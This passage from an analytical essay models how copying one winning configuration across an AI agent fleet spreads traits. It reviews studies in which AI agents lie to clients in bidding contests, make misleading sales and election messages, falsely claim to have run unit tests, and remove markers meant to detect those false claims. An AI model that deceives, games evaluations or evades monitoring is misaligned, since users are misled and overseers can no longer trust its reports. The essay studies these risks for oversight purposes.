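A probability of 25% is also an average over many fleets. Three out of four end up with no agents that have the habit, and in the fourth every agent has it. The average and the typical case also differ, though less sharply, wherever family sizes are very unequal. Okada and Hallatschek (2021), in *Dynamic sampling bias and overdispersion induced by skewed offspring distributions*, simulated neutral variants that started at a frequency of 1%. The mean frequency over 10,000 runs stayed at 1%, as neutrality requires, but the median fell towards zero. The more common type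 has more individuals, so it is more likely to produce an exceptionally large family. In most runs this lowers the rare type's frequency, but in a few runs the rare type produces the exceptional family and its frequency jumps.

They also found that the rare jumps distort measurements. In small sets of runs, which usually contain no large jump, the average squared change in frequency grew with time at a different rate than in large sets. Observing only a handful of fleets would mislead in the same way, because a neutral trait with a 5% chance of fixing will probably be absent from all of them.

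The rule that neutral variants become fixed at the mutation rate also carries over. Suppose each new candidate has a 5% chance of carrying a new, irrelevant quirk. The winner then has a 5% chance too, so the fleet acquires such a quirk about once every 20 rounds. Testing 800 candidates instead of eight doesn't change this rate, just as population size doesn't change it in biology.

### When one parent replaces part of the population

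*Coalescent Processes When the Distribution of Offspring Number Among Individuals Is Highly Skewed* (Eldon and Wakeley, 2006) develops a family of models between Wright–Fisher reproduction and wholesale copying to explain patterns of genetic diversity. *The equilibrium allele frequency distribution for a population with reproductive skew* (Der and Plotkin, 2018) describes a general version. At each step, one random individual supplies U members of the next generation, and N − U random others survive. If U is always 2, this is the Moran model. In Eldon and Wakeley's version, most steps are Moran steps, but occasionally the parent's offspring make up a fixed fraction ψ of the population.

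Suppose that a neutral variant has frequency x when such an event happens. The parent is a carrier with probability x, and the frequency then rises by ψ(1 − x). Otherwise it falls by ψx. For a variant at 10%:

| Fraction replaced (ψ) | Frequency if the parent is a carrier (10% chance) | Frequency if it is not (90% chance) | Effective size, counted in events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 9% | about 100 |
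| 0.5 | 55% | 5% | about 4 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 |

The average of the two outcomes is 10% in every row. When one parent's offspring replace a fraction ψ of the population, the effective size is roughly 1/ψ², because two individuals share that parent only if both belong to the replaced fraction, which happens with probability close to ψ². In a large population, the effective size therefore doesn't depend on the population size N. Copying one agent across the whole fleet gives ψ = 1, and updating only part of the fleet gives a value between 0 and 1.

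Der and Plotkin call the process with ψ = 1 the "star" process. A variant's frequency stays constant until a replacement event, then jumps straight to 0% or 100%. A biologist would find no intermediate stage, however often they sampled the population.

Long-run data may not reveal which process is at work. If mutation keeps reintroducing both variants, each process settles into a stable distribution of frequencies. Der and Plotkin show that this distribution has the same mean and variance in all of these models once mutation is scaled to the strength of drift, and that the distribution of family sizes cannot in general be recovered from it. The mutation rates can be recovered, so the difficulty is specific to inferring how reproduction works.

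### The same effective size with different outcomes

Two populations with the same effective size can still differ in how drift affects a variant's fate. *Generalized population models and the nature of genetic drift* (Der, Epstein and Plotkin, 2011) compares models in which a neutral variant's frequency has the same mean and variance, from one generation to the next, as in the Wright–Fisher model, so all of them have the same effective size. Diversity declines at the same average rate in each model, but the time until a neutral variant is lost or fixed, and the chance that a favoured one fixes, can differ by orders of magnitude.

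In a hypothetical population of 10,000, each individual leaves exactly one offspring in a typical generation, but about once in 10,000 generations the offspring of one random individual replace everyone. The average chance that two individuals share a parent is 1 in 10,000 per generation, so the effective size is 10,000, as in the Wright–Fisher model. But a new neutral mutant takes 10,000 generations on average to be fixed or lost, compared with about 18 in the Wright–Fisher model.

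A favoured variant does much better here than under Wright–Fisher reproduction. Der's thesis gives formulas for several models of equal effective size, in the limit of a large population. For a variant with an advantage of s = 0.001 that starts at a frequency of 1% in a population of 10,000, they give:

| Model | Chance of fixation |
|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 10% |
| Wright–Fisher | 18% |
| Even reproduction with rare total replacement | 64% |
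| Highest possible | 100% |

Between replacements there is almost no drift, so the variant's advantage raises its frequency steadily, and after about 4,600 generations half the population carries it. The chance that no replacement has happened by then is 63%. A replacement after that point probably favours the variant, and an earlier one probably eliminates it. The exceptions, late replacements that eliminate the variant and early ones that favour it, nearly cancel out, so the overall figure of 64% is close to 63%.

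The contrast is even greater for a single new mutant. With s = 0.01 and N = 10,000, a Wright–Fisher mutant fixes about 2% of the time, while the formula for rare total replacement gives about 91% for a single carrier. Der similarly estimates that, in the extreme models, a single mutant's chance of fixing can be anywhere between s and 1. The Wright–Fisher value of 2s is near the bottom of that range.

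The model with the highest chance of fixation is artificial. Each generation, the number of carriers either stays the same, falls by one or jumps to the entire population. Fixation becomes certain once Ns reaches 1, which here means an advantage of only 0.01%. But Der and colleagues report that some of the models with large jumps fit data from fruit fly populations better, in certain respects, than the Wright–Fisher model does.

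A later paper seems to say the opposite. Birkner, Boenkost and colleagues (2024), in *On the fixation probability of an advantageous allele in a population with skewed offspring distribution*, prove that more unequal families lower a favoured mutant's chance of fixing. In their model, the probability that a parent has k offspring falls off roughly as k^(−1−α), with α between 1 and 2, so a smaller α means more very large families. A single mutant with a moderate advantage s fixes with probability close to

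(αs)^(1/(α−1))

At α = 2 this is Haldane's 2s. With s = 0.01 in a population of 100 million, the chance of fixation is 2% at α = 2, about 0.7% at α = 1.8, and about 0.02% at α = 1.5. Okada and Hallatschek found the same dependence on s earlier, by a less rigorous argument. They explain that when a variant needs a jackpot to fix, the luck of getting one matters more than a small difference in fitness.

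The two results are compatible because they hold different things constant. Der and colleagues fix the variance in family size. Enormous families must then be rare and reproduction nearly even the rest of the time, which gives selection long undisturbed periods. Birkner and colleagues fix the population size and the rate at which individuals die. Large families then add to the ordinary turnover and reduce the effective size, because the variance in family size grows without limit as the population gets larger. In Okada and Hallatschek's version, drift in a population of 100 million with α = 1.5 acts over about 10,000 generations instead of 100 million.

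Wholesale copying after every round is closer to what Birkner and colleagues describe, since the operator leaves no time for a better type to spread before the next replacement. In a related model they discuss, every reproduction event replaces a substantial fraction of the population. A single fitter individual then has a chance of fixing only of order 1/N, the same order as for a neutral one, because it has a 1 in N chance of being the parent at each event and may well die otherwise.

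But in that model, fitness doesn't affect which individual becomes the parent, only how many offspring it has. When an operator copies an agent, quality affects which candidate wins, and every winner fills the whole fleet. An advantage that acts before the copying can therefore matter a great deal even when the effective size is 1.

### Lucky and selected parents in Atlantic cod

Biologists use the term "sweepstakes reproduction" when a few parents supply much of the next generation. Birkner and colleagues list genomic evidence from Atlantic cod, Japanese sardine, the tuberculosis bacterium and influenza for the kind of family tree it produces. Cod are a useful comparison for a fleet because the cause of their large families is in dispute.

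The number of surviving cod falls exponentially with age, while the number of eggs each female produces rises exponentially. A few females live for 25 years or more, and their egg production is still increasing. As a result, fewer and fewer females produce a larger and larger share of the eggs. According to *Sweepstakes reproductive success via pervasive and recurrent selective sweeps*, these old females may have survived by luck, or they may be very fit and have survived every round of selection.

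Both explanations predict a few huge families, so counting offspring cannot distinguish them. The researchers instead counted how many genetic variants appear once in a sample, how many appear twice, and so on, and compared the counts with a model of random jackpots that has the same parameter α as above. The best-fitting α was about 1.35 for rare variants and lower for more common ones, down to about 1.0. A single process of random jackpots should have one value of α, so the mismatch counts against pure luck. The researchers prefer the explanation in the paper's title, repeated sweeps by favoured variants.

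Rejecting one model of random jackpots does not show that every old female owes her position to her genes, since luck and fitness could both contribute. Cod also differ from a fleet, because no cod is the mother of an entire generation and each of her offspring gets half of its genes from its father. But in both cases, the number of descendants alone does not show that the ancestor was better than its rivals. To tell whether a configuration copied to 10,000 agents was better, one has to know how the operator chose it.

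### Is choosing a winner drift?

The neutral results above assume that the operator chose the winner at random. If the operator used a test instead, whether "drift" is the right word depends on what drift is, which philosophers of biology have debated since the 1980s.

John Beatty, Jonathan Hodge and Roberta Millstein define drift by how a process samples individuals. Drift is indiscriminate sampling, in which physical differences between individuals play no causal role in who reproduces, while selection is discriminate sampling, in which they do. Suppose a population contains green and brown beetles. If a falling tree crushes mostly brown ones because they happened to be underneath it, the change is due to drift. If birds eat mostly brown ones because they are easier to see against the leaves, the change is due to selection, even if the same number of each color die.

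Under this definition, copying one winner can be selection with respect to one trait and drift with respect to another. The operator discriminates between candidates by score, so the choice is selection with respect to any skills that raise the score. The needless summaries in the earlier example don't affect the score and aren't associated with anything that does. The choice is therefore indiscriminate with respect to them, so their chance of fixing equals their frequency among the candidates.

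The neutral calculation applies only if a habit is unrelated to test scores. A habit that the tests ignore may still be more common among high-scoring candidates, for instance because the same change to the prompt produced both the habit and the higher score. Its chance of fixation is then higher than its frequency.

Robert Brandon has defended a different definition, under which drift is any departure from the result expected from the differences in fitness. If a worse candidate gets a higher score by luck, Brandon's definition counts this as drift. Millstein separates a process from its outcome, so under her definition the operator has still carried out discriminate sampling, but with an unlikely outcome.

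Some philosophers deny that drift is a cause. In their view it is only sampling error, a statistical property of a finite number of births and deaths, like the margin of error in an opinion poll. Hayley Clatterbuck argues that this view owes much of its appeal to the Wright–Fisher model, in which population size alone determines the strength of drift. In other models, populations with the same size and fitness differences behave differently because they sample parents differently. Intervening on the sampling could therefore change what happens to the population, as we would expect if drift were a cause.

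An operator can carry out this intervention by changing how many agents supply the copies. With the same 10,000 agents and the same scores, the effective size is 9,999 if the top half supplies the copies and 1 if a single agent does. Someone who regards drift as mere sampling error could consistently answer that the copying rule is the cause and that drift is just a name for the scatter it produces. No prediction about a fleet depends on rejecting that view. But Clatterbuck's warning against defining drift by the Wright–Fisher model matters in practice here, because anyone who defined it that way would expect a large fleet to have little drift.

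### How often the worse candidate wins

In wholesale copying, chance determines which candidate carries an irrelevant trait, and it also affects the test results. Suppose two candidates have true success rates of 70% and 72%, and the operator gives each 500 separate test tasks and copies the higher scorer to the whole fleet.

The measured success rate of each candidate varies around its true rate with a variance of q(1 − q)/500, where q is the true rate. The variance of the difference between the two measured rates is the sum of these:

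(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.28)/500 ≈ 0.00082

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 2.9 percentage points. The true difference of 2 points is therefore only 0.7 standard deviations, and a normal distribution falls at least that far below its mean about 24% of the time. If the operator breaks ties by tossing a coin, the worse candidate wins nearly one comparison in four. More tasks make this less likely:

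| Test tasks per candidate | Chance that the worse candidate wins |
|---|---|
| 60 | 40% |
| 500 | 24% |
| 2,000 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% |

The three systems for improving coding agents described earlier scored within two tasks of each other on a benchmark with the same number of tasks as the first row. When the true difference is 2 points, a test of that size is not much better than a coin toss.

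The operator can pick the better candidate more often, without adding tasks, by giving both candidates the same ones. Both will pass or both will fail many of the tasks, and these don't affect the difference between their scores. Suppose that only the better candidate succeeds on 6% of tasks, only the worse one succeeds on 4%, and both get the same result on the other 90%. With 500 shared tasks, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 1.4 points, and the worse candidate wins about 8% of the time.

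Adding candidates makes it harder to find the best one, because it has to outscore the luckiest of its rivals. Suppose one candidate has a true success rate of 72%, seven have 70%, and each is tested on 500 separate tasks. The best one wins about 38% of the time. With 5,000 tasks each, it wins about 93% of the time.

None of these calculations depends on the size of the fleet. A worse candidate is equally likely to win whether the operator plans to copy the winner to 100 agents or 100,000, but in the larger fleet a thousand times as many agents end up with the worse configuration.

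In biological populations, by contrast, size protects against this kind of mistake. If half of a Wright–Fisher population carries a type with a 1% disadvantage, Kimura's formula gives that type a 27% chance of fixing when N is 100, about 1 in 22,000 when N is 1,000, and about 4 in 10⁴⁴ when N is 10,000. An operator who relies on one test compares the candidates once, but in a large population the two types compete again through thousands of births and deaths each generation, so the worse type would need a very long run of luck to eliminate the better one.

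The number of test tasks therefore affects an operator's choice roughly as population size affects natural selection. A success rate of 70% against 72% is a disadvantage of about 2.8%. If both types started in equal numbers, the type with that disadvantage would have a 24% chance of fixing in a Wright–Fisher population of about 40, and a 1.4% chance in one of about 150. These populations correspond to tests of 500 and 5,000 tasks, regardless of how many agents the operator runs.

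The worse candidate wins much less often than Kimura's formula predicts with an effective size of 1. Putting the effective size into the formula is the usual way to adapt it to unequal families, and with Nₑ = 1 it gives the worse candidate a 49% chance. This would be correct if the operator drew one parent in a lottery with 70 tickets for the worse candidate and 72 for the better one. But the operator ranks the candidates by their results on 500 tasks, which uses far more information than such a lottery. The effective size of 1 correctly describes what happens to neutral traits and to diversity, but it doesn't measure how well the operator can tell the candidates apart.

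It is useful in practice to distinguish test noise from indiscriminate sampling, whatever one calls drift, because adding tasks to the test reduces only the noise. Going from 500 to 5,000 tasks reduces the worse candidate's chance of winning from 24% to 1.4%. But two of the eight candidates also write needless summaries, which the test doesn't measure. Even a perfect test, which always found the most capable candidate, would leave the summaries with a 25% chance of reaching every agent.

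## How a misleading trait gets into the winning configuration

A misleading trait can do a lot of harm, and copying spreads it through a fleet as quickly as a habit that does little harm even when every agent has it, such as writing needless summaries. For example, the winning candidate might be a coding agent that reports unfinished work as finished. It could have this trait for any of three reasons.

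The trait may raise the score because it misleads the evaluators. If they read the agent's report instead of running its code, a false claim of success earns as much credit as a true one. Flattery can also raise the scores that human raters give. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users.

The trait may instead hitchhike, spreading because agents inherit it together with something that selection favours. Suppose a developer adds a line to the prompt telling the agent to be decisive. Agents with this line finish more tasks, but they also stop mentioning the parts they left undone. The evaluators run the code and ignore the reports, so the misleading reports don't raise the score themselves, but they spread because the line that causes them does.

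Finally, the trait may be there by chance, because the winning candidate happened to have it for reasons unrelated to the score.

### Hitchhiking and recombination

John Maynard Smith and John Haigh introduced the term "hitch-hiking" to genetics in 1974. A favourable mutation arises on one chromosome, near other variants that the chromosome already carries. As the mutation spreads, those variants spread with it, even if they are useless or slightly harmful.

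In sexual organisms, recombination can separate a favourable mutation from the gene variants near it. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, the two copies of each chromosome swap segments, so the mutation can end up on a chromosome without its original neighbour. The further apart two genes are, the more often a swap falls between them.

The favoured mutation from the earlier worked example, with an advantage of 1%, shows how much this matters. In a population with 10,000 copies of the chromosome, the simple growth rule gives it about 1,840 generations to spread. A swap separates it from its neighbour only if the other chromosome lacks the mutation, which is true about half the time, averaged over the whole rise. That leaves the equivalent of 920 generations in which a swap can separate the pair. If a swap falls between the two genes with probability r per generation, the share of the population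 that ends up with the neighbour is roughly (1 − r)^920:

| Chance of a swap between the genes, per generation | Share of the population left with the neighbour |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| None | 100% |

Most of the human Y chromosome does not exchange DNA with another chromosome, so harmful variants can become fixed on it by hitchhiking. Some biologists think this is why it has so few working genes.

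An operator who copies a whole configuration is in the bottom row. Every part of the winner reaches every agent, even unrelated parts, so the operator can separate them only before copying. For example, the operator could move the winner's new tool into the old configuration without the new prompt and test the result. The ELITE system does something similar when it combines mechanisms from several modified agents. Separating parts this way is practical for tools, prompts and settings, which are separate pieces of text or code. It is much harder for a model's weights, because a trait that comes from training rarely sits in a replaceable part.

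Biologists also use "hitchhiking" when a neutral variant spreads because it happened to be on the chromosome where a favourable mutation arose. Before the mutation arises, the variant is no more likely to spread than any other neutral variant, because the mutation could arise next to a rival instead. John Gillespie called the resulting changes in frequency "genetic draft", and like drift, they are random. In a fleet, a trait that spreads this way has spread by chance. Hitchhiking improves a trait's odds only if the trait and the advantage tend to occur together, as they do when one line of a prompt causes both.

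### A dairy bull with a lethal mutation

Dairy breeders chose the Holstein bull Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, born in 1962, on measured performance, because his daughters gave a lot of milk. Through artificial insemination he had more than 16,000 daughters, and each inherited half of his genome.

Chief also carried a mutation in a gene called APAF1, which embryos need to develop. An animal with one damaged copy is healthy, but an embryo with two dies. Adams, Sonstegard and colleagues (2016) traced the mutation to Chief in *Identification of a nonsense mutation in APAF1* and estimated that it had caused 525,000 spontaneous abortions worldwide over 35 years, at a cost of about $420 million.

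The mutation did not improve milk yield. It spread because breeders wanted the rest of Chief's genome, and they could not detect it from milk production records. Early pregnancy losses did not expose it either, because they are common in cattle for other reasons. Geneticists found it when they noticed that a stretch of Chief's chromosome 5 never appeared in two copies. Among 246,773 Holsteins that a commercial service tested, 5,299 had one copy of the mutation and none had two. If two copies were harmless, random mating would have produced about 28 animals with two copies.

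Breeders could then remove the mutation without giving up Chief's other genes. Each of his offspring had a 50% chance of not inheriting it, so breeders had plenty of descendants without it to choose from. According to Adams and colleagues, the share of carriers fell from 8% in earlier decades to 2% by 2015. If Chief had been an agent configuration, all of his copies would have had the mutation, so none could have supplied a version without it.

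Chief's second, working copy of the gene protected him from the mutation's effects, but an agent has no second copy of its configuration to mask a misleading trait. The trait therefore affects behaviour in every agent that has it, and stays hidden only if the tests don't cover it.

### A model with 100 candidates

A misleading trait that raises test scores can be much more likely to win than its frequency suggests. Suppose an operator tests 100 candidates, each with a 5% chance of carrying the trait. The scores of candidates without it follow a normal distribution, and the trait adds half a standard deviation to a candidate's score. If the candidates' success rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the trait adds 2 points.

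Carriers are more common among high scorers. At a score x standard deviations above the average for non-carriers, the height of the carriers' bell curve divided by the height of the non-carriers' is

e^(x/2 − 1/8)

The best of the 100 candidates scores about 2.55 on average, and at that score the ratio is about 3.2. The odds that any one candidate is a carrier are 5 to 95. Multiplying by 3.2 gives odds of about 1 to 6 that the winner is a carrier, or a 14% chance. Averaging over all possible winning scores gives 14.5%, compared with 5% for a neutral trait.

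Over ten independent rounds, the chance that a carrier wins at least once is 1 − 0.855^10, or about 79%. For a neutral trait it is 40%. Testing more candidates makes a carrier more likely to win:

| Candidates per round | Average winning score, in standard deviations | Chance that a carrier wins one round | Chance of at least one win in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 2.6 | 14.5% | 79% |
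| 1,000 | 3.3 | 20% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 25% | 94% |

The trait's advantage is the same in every row, but adding candidates pushes the winning score further into the tail of the bell curve, where non-carriers become scarce faster than carriers. The effect grows slowly and depends on the shape of the tail. If high scores thinned out more gradually, as in an exponential distribution, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers would level off and adding more candidates would make no difference.

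The size of the advantage matters more. A trait that raises its carriers' scores by one standard deviation wins a round with 100 candidates about 32% of the time, and it has about a 98% chance of winning at least once in ten rounds. A trait that lowers its carriers' scores by half a standard deviation, perhaps because the evaluators sometimes catch it, still wins a little over 1% of rounds.

The meaning of the 79% figure depends on where each round's candidates come from. If the operator builds them from scratch every time, a carrier's win lasts only until the next round, and the fleet has the trait about 14.5% of the time. If the candidates are modified versions of the previous winner, they all inherit the trait after its first win. Unless a later modification removes it, 79% is the chance that the whole fleet has the trait after ten rounds.

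The calculation is the same whether the half-standard-deviation advantage comes from misled evaluators or from hitchhiking. It also assumes that misleading agents have an advantage, and only theory or experiment can show whether they do.

### A theory in which selection favours deception

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers AI systems that design their own successors. People decide how much computing power each system's successors receive, and this amount is the system's fitness. In one version of the model, fitness is the sum of a part that comes from real capability and a part that comes from deceiving the people who judge the systems. Harris proves that, under certain conditions, selection drives both parts to the highest values any system can reach.

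The proof requires fitness to have an upper limit and every system to have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which then produces only further copies. A good design therefore can't disappear just because its successors are worse. Locked copies of the fittest systems multiply faster than everything else, so the population's average fitness approaches the maximum.

Suppose fitness is the sum of capability, which can contribute at most 10 units, and deception, which can contribute at most 2, so the maximum is 12. Once the population's average fitness reaches 11.9, deception must be contributing at least 1.9 of it, even if capability contributes its full 10. As the average approaches 12, both contributions approach their maximums.

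This model uses fitness-proportional selection, so each type's share of the population grows in proportion to its fitness. If deceptive systems with a fitness of 12 compete only with equally capable honest systems with a fitness of 10, the ratio of deceptive to honest systems grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation. Starting from 1 in 10,000, the deceptive systems need about 51 generations to reach half the population. Copying a single winner across the whole fleet would spread deception in one round, but only if that winner were deceptive.

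The theorem does not give the probability of such a win, because its model leaves out drift and finite population size. The model tracks exact shares, so a design with a millionth of the population never dies out by bad luck. The population also approaches complete takeover only as time goes to infinity, with no fixed time by which it must happen. The 100-candidate model covers the opposite case, with few candidates, one winner and a definite probability that the winner lacks the trait.

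The theorem also assumes that capability and deception evolve independently. A system can have any combination of the two, and a deceptive one is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. If an agent that kept an honest record of its unfinished work also did better work, the best combination might include little deception, and the proof would fail. Harris also lists the simplifications that systems do not communicate with or react to each other and cannot merge their code. The model therefore has no equivalent of recombination.

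Harris provisionally advises basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving human judges, though Harris acknowledges that systems could still exploit flaws in an automated test.

### Deception in a bidding contest

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai et al., 2026) tests whether agents that revise their own strategies become more deceptive when they compete. In each of its 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a contract. Each agent knows its own true costs and abilities, but the client sees only what the bidders say. In one scenario, a client needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000, and neither bidder can honestly offer both. One is within budget but needs 21 days, and the other can finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500.

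After a session, the agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. It did this only once. A separate model, GPT-4o, played the client, and it also acted as an auditor that compared the bidders' statements with their true profiles. The researchers tested six models. The results below are for bidders whose instructions did not mention deception:

| Model | Contracts won, before → after | Sessions with at least one falsehood, before → after |
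|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that competition pushes self-revising agents towards deception, though every model was already deceptive in at least 84% of sessions before any revision, and the increases were only 4 to 8 percentage points. The agents' success rose far more than their deception did. Much of what they learned may therefore have been something else, such as how to address the client's requirements.

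The win rates are also hard to interpret. The "before" figures match those from a format in which each bidder makes one pitch. There, neither bidder won more than 10% of contracts when the instructions did not mention deception, although the client was instructed to name a winner. The researchers do not explain who won the rest. They also report the share of an agent's turns that contain a falsehood. With one pitch per session, this should equal the share of sessions with a falsehood, but for Qwen the two figures are 52% and 88%. The researchers did check GPT-4o against two human experts on 50 sessions. The experts agreed with its choice of winner 96% of the time and largely agreed about which turns were deceptive.

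In a smaller experiment with ten scenarios and three models, the researchers steered the revisions. Gemini won every contract after guidance to compete honestly, so deception was not necessary for success. The auditor still found falsehoods in roughly 40% of turns, however. Deceptive strategies seemed to transfer better when the researchers tried strategies developed in one scenario in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every time with a deceptive strategy, while Qwen won 67% of the time with an honest one. If this holds more widely, a deceptive configuration could keep its advantage when an operator copies it to agents with very different jobs.

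The study revises individual agents and never copies a winner to the others, so it doesn't measure fixation. It is more relevant to how common the trait might be among the candidates. If 90% of candidates mislead clients in a situation like this, a winner picked at random has a 90% chance of doing so. With 100 candidates, an advantage of half a standard deviation would raise that only to about 97%, because nearly every candidate already has the trait.

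*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that also found deception no one had requested. Language-model agents competed for industrial, military and ecological resources, and could announce whom they planned to attack and then do something different. Some misled their neighbours even without permission to lie, and explicit permission mainly led to more bluffing and diversion. The agents lied less when they received information about the state of the shared environment. This supports the idea that such models can start out deceptive in competitive settings, but the game did not select between configurations, so it does not test whether selection increases deception.

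### Training on what an audience prefers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, come closer to measuring selection. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty readers with different personalities, who each chose the message they preferred. The researchers then trained the model only on the messages that most readers preferred.

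This is truncation selection with T = 1/2, applied to messages instead of agents. The selected messages then change the model's weights, so whatever they have in common can become part of the configuration. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. The table shows the results for that version. The first column gives the trained model's win rate against its untrained self, in percentage points above 50%. The others give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other two tasks):

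| Model and task | Gain in win rate | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. After training, one pitch for a watch case described it as silicone, which the product description did not mention. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of at least 78. In the sixth case, Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

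The paper's abstract reports these changes as relative increases, which sound much larger. For instance, disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6%, but it started at only 1.7%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but according to the results table, those two figures come from different versions of the training.

The figures help somewhat to distinguish misled readers from hitchhiking. One extra misleading message can turn at most one loss into a win. The share of Llama's sales pitches that GPT-4o flagged rose by 0.3 percentage points, so the extra misrepresentation can explain at most 0.3 of the model's 5.9-point gain. Unless GPT-4o missed many misleading pitches, most of the gain must have come from something else, such as a livelier style. The misrepresentation seems more likely to have hitchhiked on that style than to have caused the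 model's success. For Qwen's posts, the extra misrepresentation can explain at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points gained, so misled readers may have contributed more there.

Real people, like the simulated readers, preferred the trained model's writing. El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after, and participants chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. This result doesn't show that false claims caused the preference.

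### When an agent removes the evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the search in which coding agents modify their own code, shows how automated tests can also reward a misleading trait. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the system started from one agent and produced a new one in each of 80 rounds. The best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted on the benchmark SWE-bench, up from 20% for the first agent. Any working agent in the archive could become a parent, but those with high scores or few offspring were more likely to.

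Zhang and colleagues warn that changes that raise a benchmark score could also introduce unwanted behaviour, and that repeated self-modification could amplify that behaviour if the benchmark doesn't measure it. They report no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents they produced. In a separate, preliminary experiment, they used the system to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up.

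The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a test of this kind in which some agents falsely claimed to have run unit tests, small programs that check whether code works. The system developed ways to flag such claims, but in some cases it removed the markers that were supposed to detect them. The false claims then continued but no longer showed up in the measurements.

An agent that removes such markers raises its score by misleading the evaluation, even when no human is judging. Automated scoring therefore prevents this only if the agent can't alter the evidence the score depends on. More generally, the US standards agency NIST says that agents that can write and run code have many ways to pass a test without doing the task, and that evaluators have already seen models modify the tests or the scoring code.

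The episode is still evidence only about candidate agents. The search kept many agents instead of copying one, its archive recorded which agent each change came from, and Zhang and colleagues did not use any of the agents they discovered in real development environments. An operator who ran the same search and copied the top scorer to a fleet would lose the other agents and the record of where each change came from, unless they kept the archive.

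### Telling the routes apart

An operator who finds a misleading trait in a winning configuration can investigate how it got there by removing only that trait and repeating the test, much as geneticists disable a gene to find out its function. The operator also needs an independent measure of how well the agent actually does its job.

| Reason the winner has the trait | Test score without the trait | Real performance without the trait | Other candidates with the trait |
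|---|---|---|---|
| It misleads the evaluators | Falls | Stays the same | Tend to score higher |
| It hitchhikes | Stays the same | Stays the same | Tend to score higher |
| Chance | Stays the same | Stays the same | Score about average |

The experiment works only if the operator can remove the trait by itself. Deleting the prompt line that tells agents to be decisive, for example, would also remove the line's benefits, so the score would fall even though the false reports had not raised it. The operator would have to keep the line and add another that requires the agent to list unfinished work.

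Distinguishing hitchhiking from chance requires data from the other candidates, and a single round rarely provides enough. With 5 carriers and 95 non-carriers, the difference between the two groups' average scores has a standard error of √(1/5 + 1/95), or about 0.46 standard deviations. An advantage of 0.5 standard deviations would therefore reach the usual threshold for statistical significance in only about one round in five, even though it nearly triples the trait's chance of winning the round. If the operator has kept every candidate's scores and can still check which ones had the trait, the standard error falls to about 0.15 after ten rounds and the advantage becomes fairly easy to detect, but a carrier has probably won at least once by then.

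## What it means to notice the trait in time

Suppose an agent that reports unfinished work as finished wins a selection round, and the operator copies it to 10,000 agents. Whether someone later notices the trait in time depends on whether we measure the number of agents that carry it at that point, the number of misleading acts they have committed, or the calendar time since it entered the fleet.

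When a trait spreads gradually, all three numbers rise together, though not at the same rate. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023) simulated how soon different monitoring systems would detect an outbreak in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*. They estimate that routine testing of hospital patients in Wuhan could have revealed COVID-19 after about 2,300 infections instead of 3,400. That is a third fewer infections but only about three days earlier, because the disease was spreading so fast. For a slow epidemic like HIV/AIDS, they estimate that hospital testing would have led to detection 110 weeks earlier.

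When one agent is copied across a whole fleet, every copy has the trait immediately, before any of them has committed a misleading act. An operator can therefore discover the trait within days of the copying, when every agent already has it.

### A model of random audits

The calculation that follows is original. Its form comes from disease surveillance, and its numbers are illustrative rather than measurements of a real fleet.

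In each period, say a week, the operator audits k randomly chosen agents and examines one task from each. If the agent carries the trait, the audit exposes it with probability q. The model also assumes that:

- the operator spreads the audits evenly over the period, and the first exposure counts as detection;
- all agents do the same amount of work;
- q stays the same however common the trait is.

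When a fraction x of the fleet carries the trait, audits expose it at a rate of kqx per period. Let E be the total work that carriers have done so far, where 1 unit is what the whole fleet does in one period. If 10% of the fleet carries the trait for five periods, E is 0.5. The chance that nobody has detected the trait by then is

e^(−kqE)

so the amount of work that carriers do before detection follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/(kq). With k = 20 audits per period and q = 0.1, the mean is half a period's work of the whole fleet.

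Now suppose that the trait starts in one agent out of 10,000 and spreads with an advantage of s = 0.05 per period. While carriers are rare, their number grows by about 5% per period, and the total work they have done is close to x/s. This reaches the mean of 1/(kq) when

x = s/(kq) = 0.05/2 = 2.5%

By then, about 250 agents carry the trait. After wholesale copying, 10,000 do.

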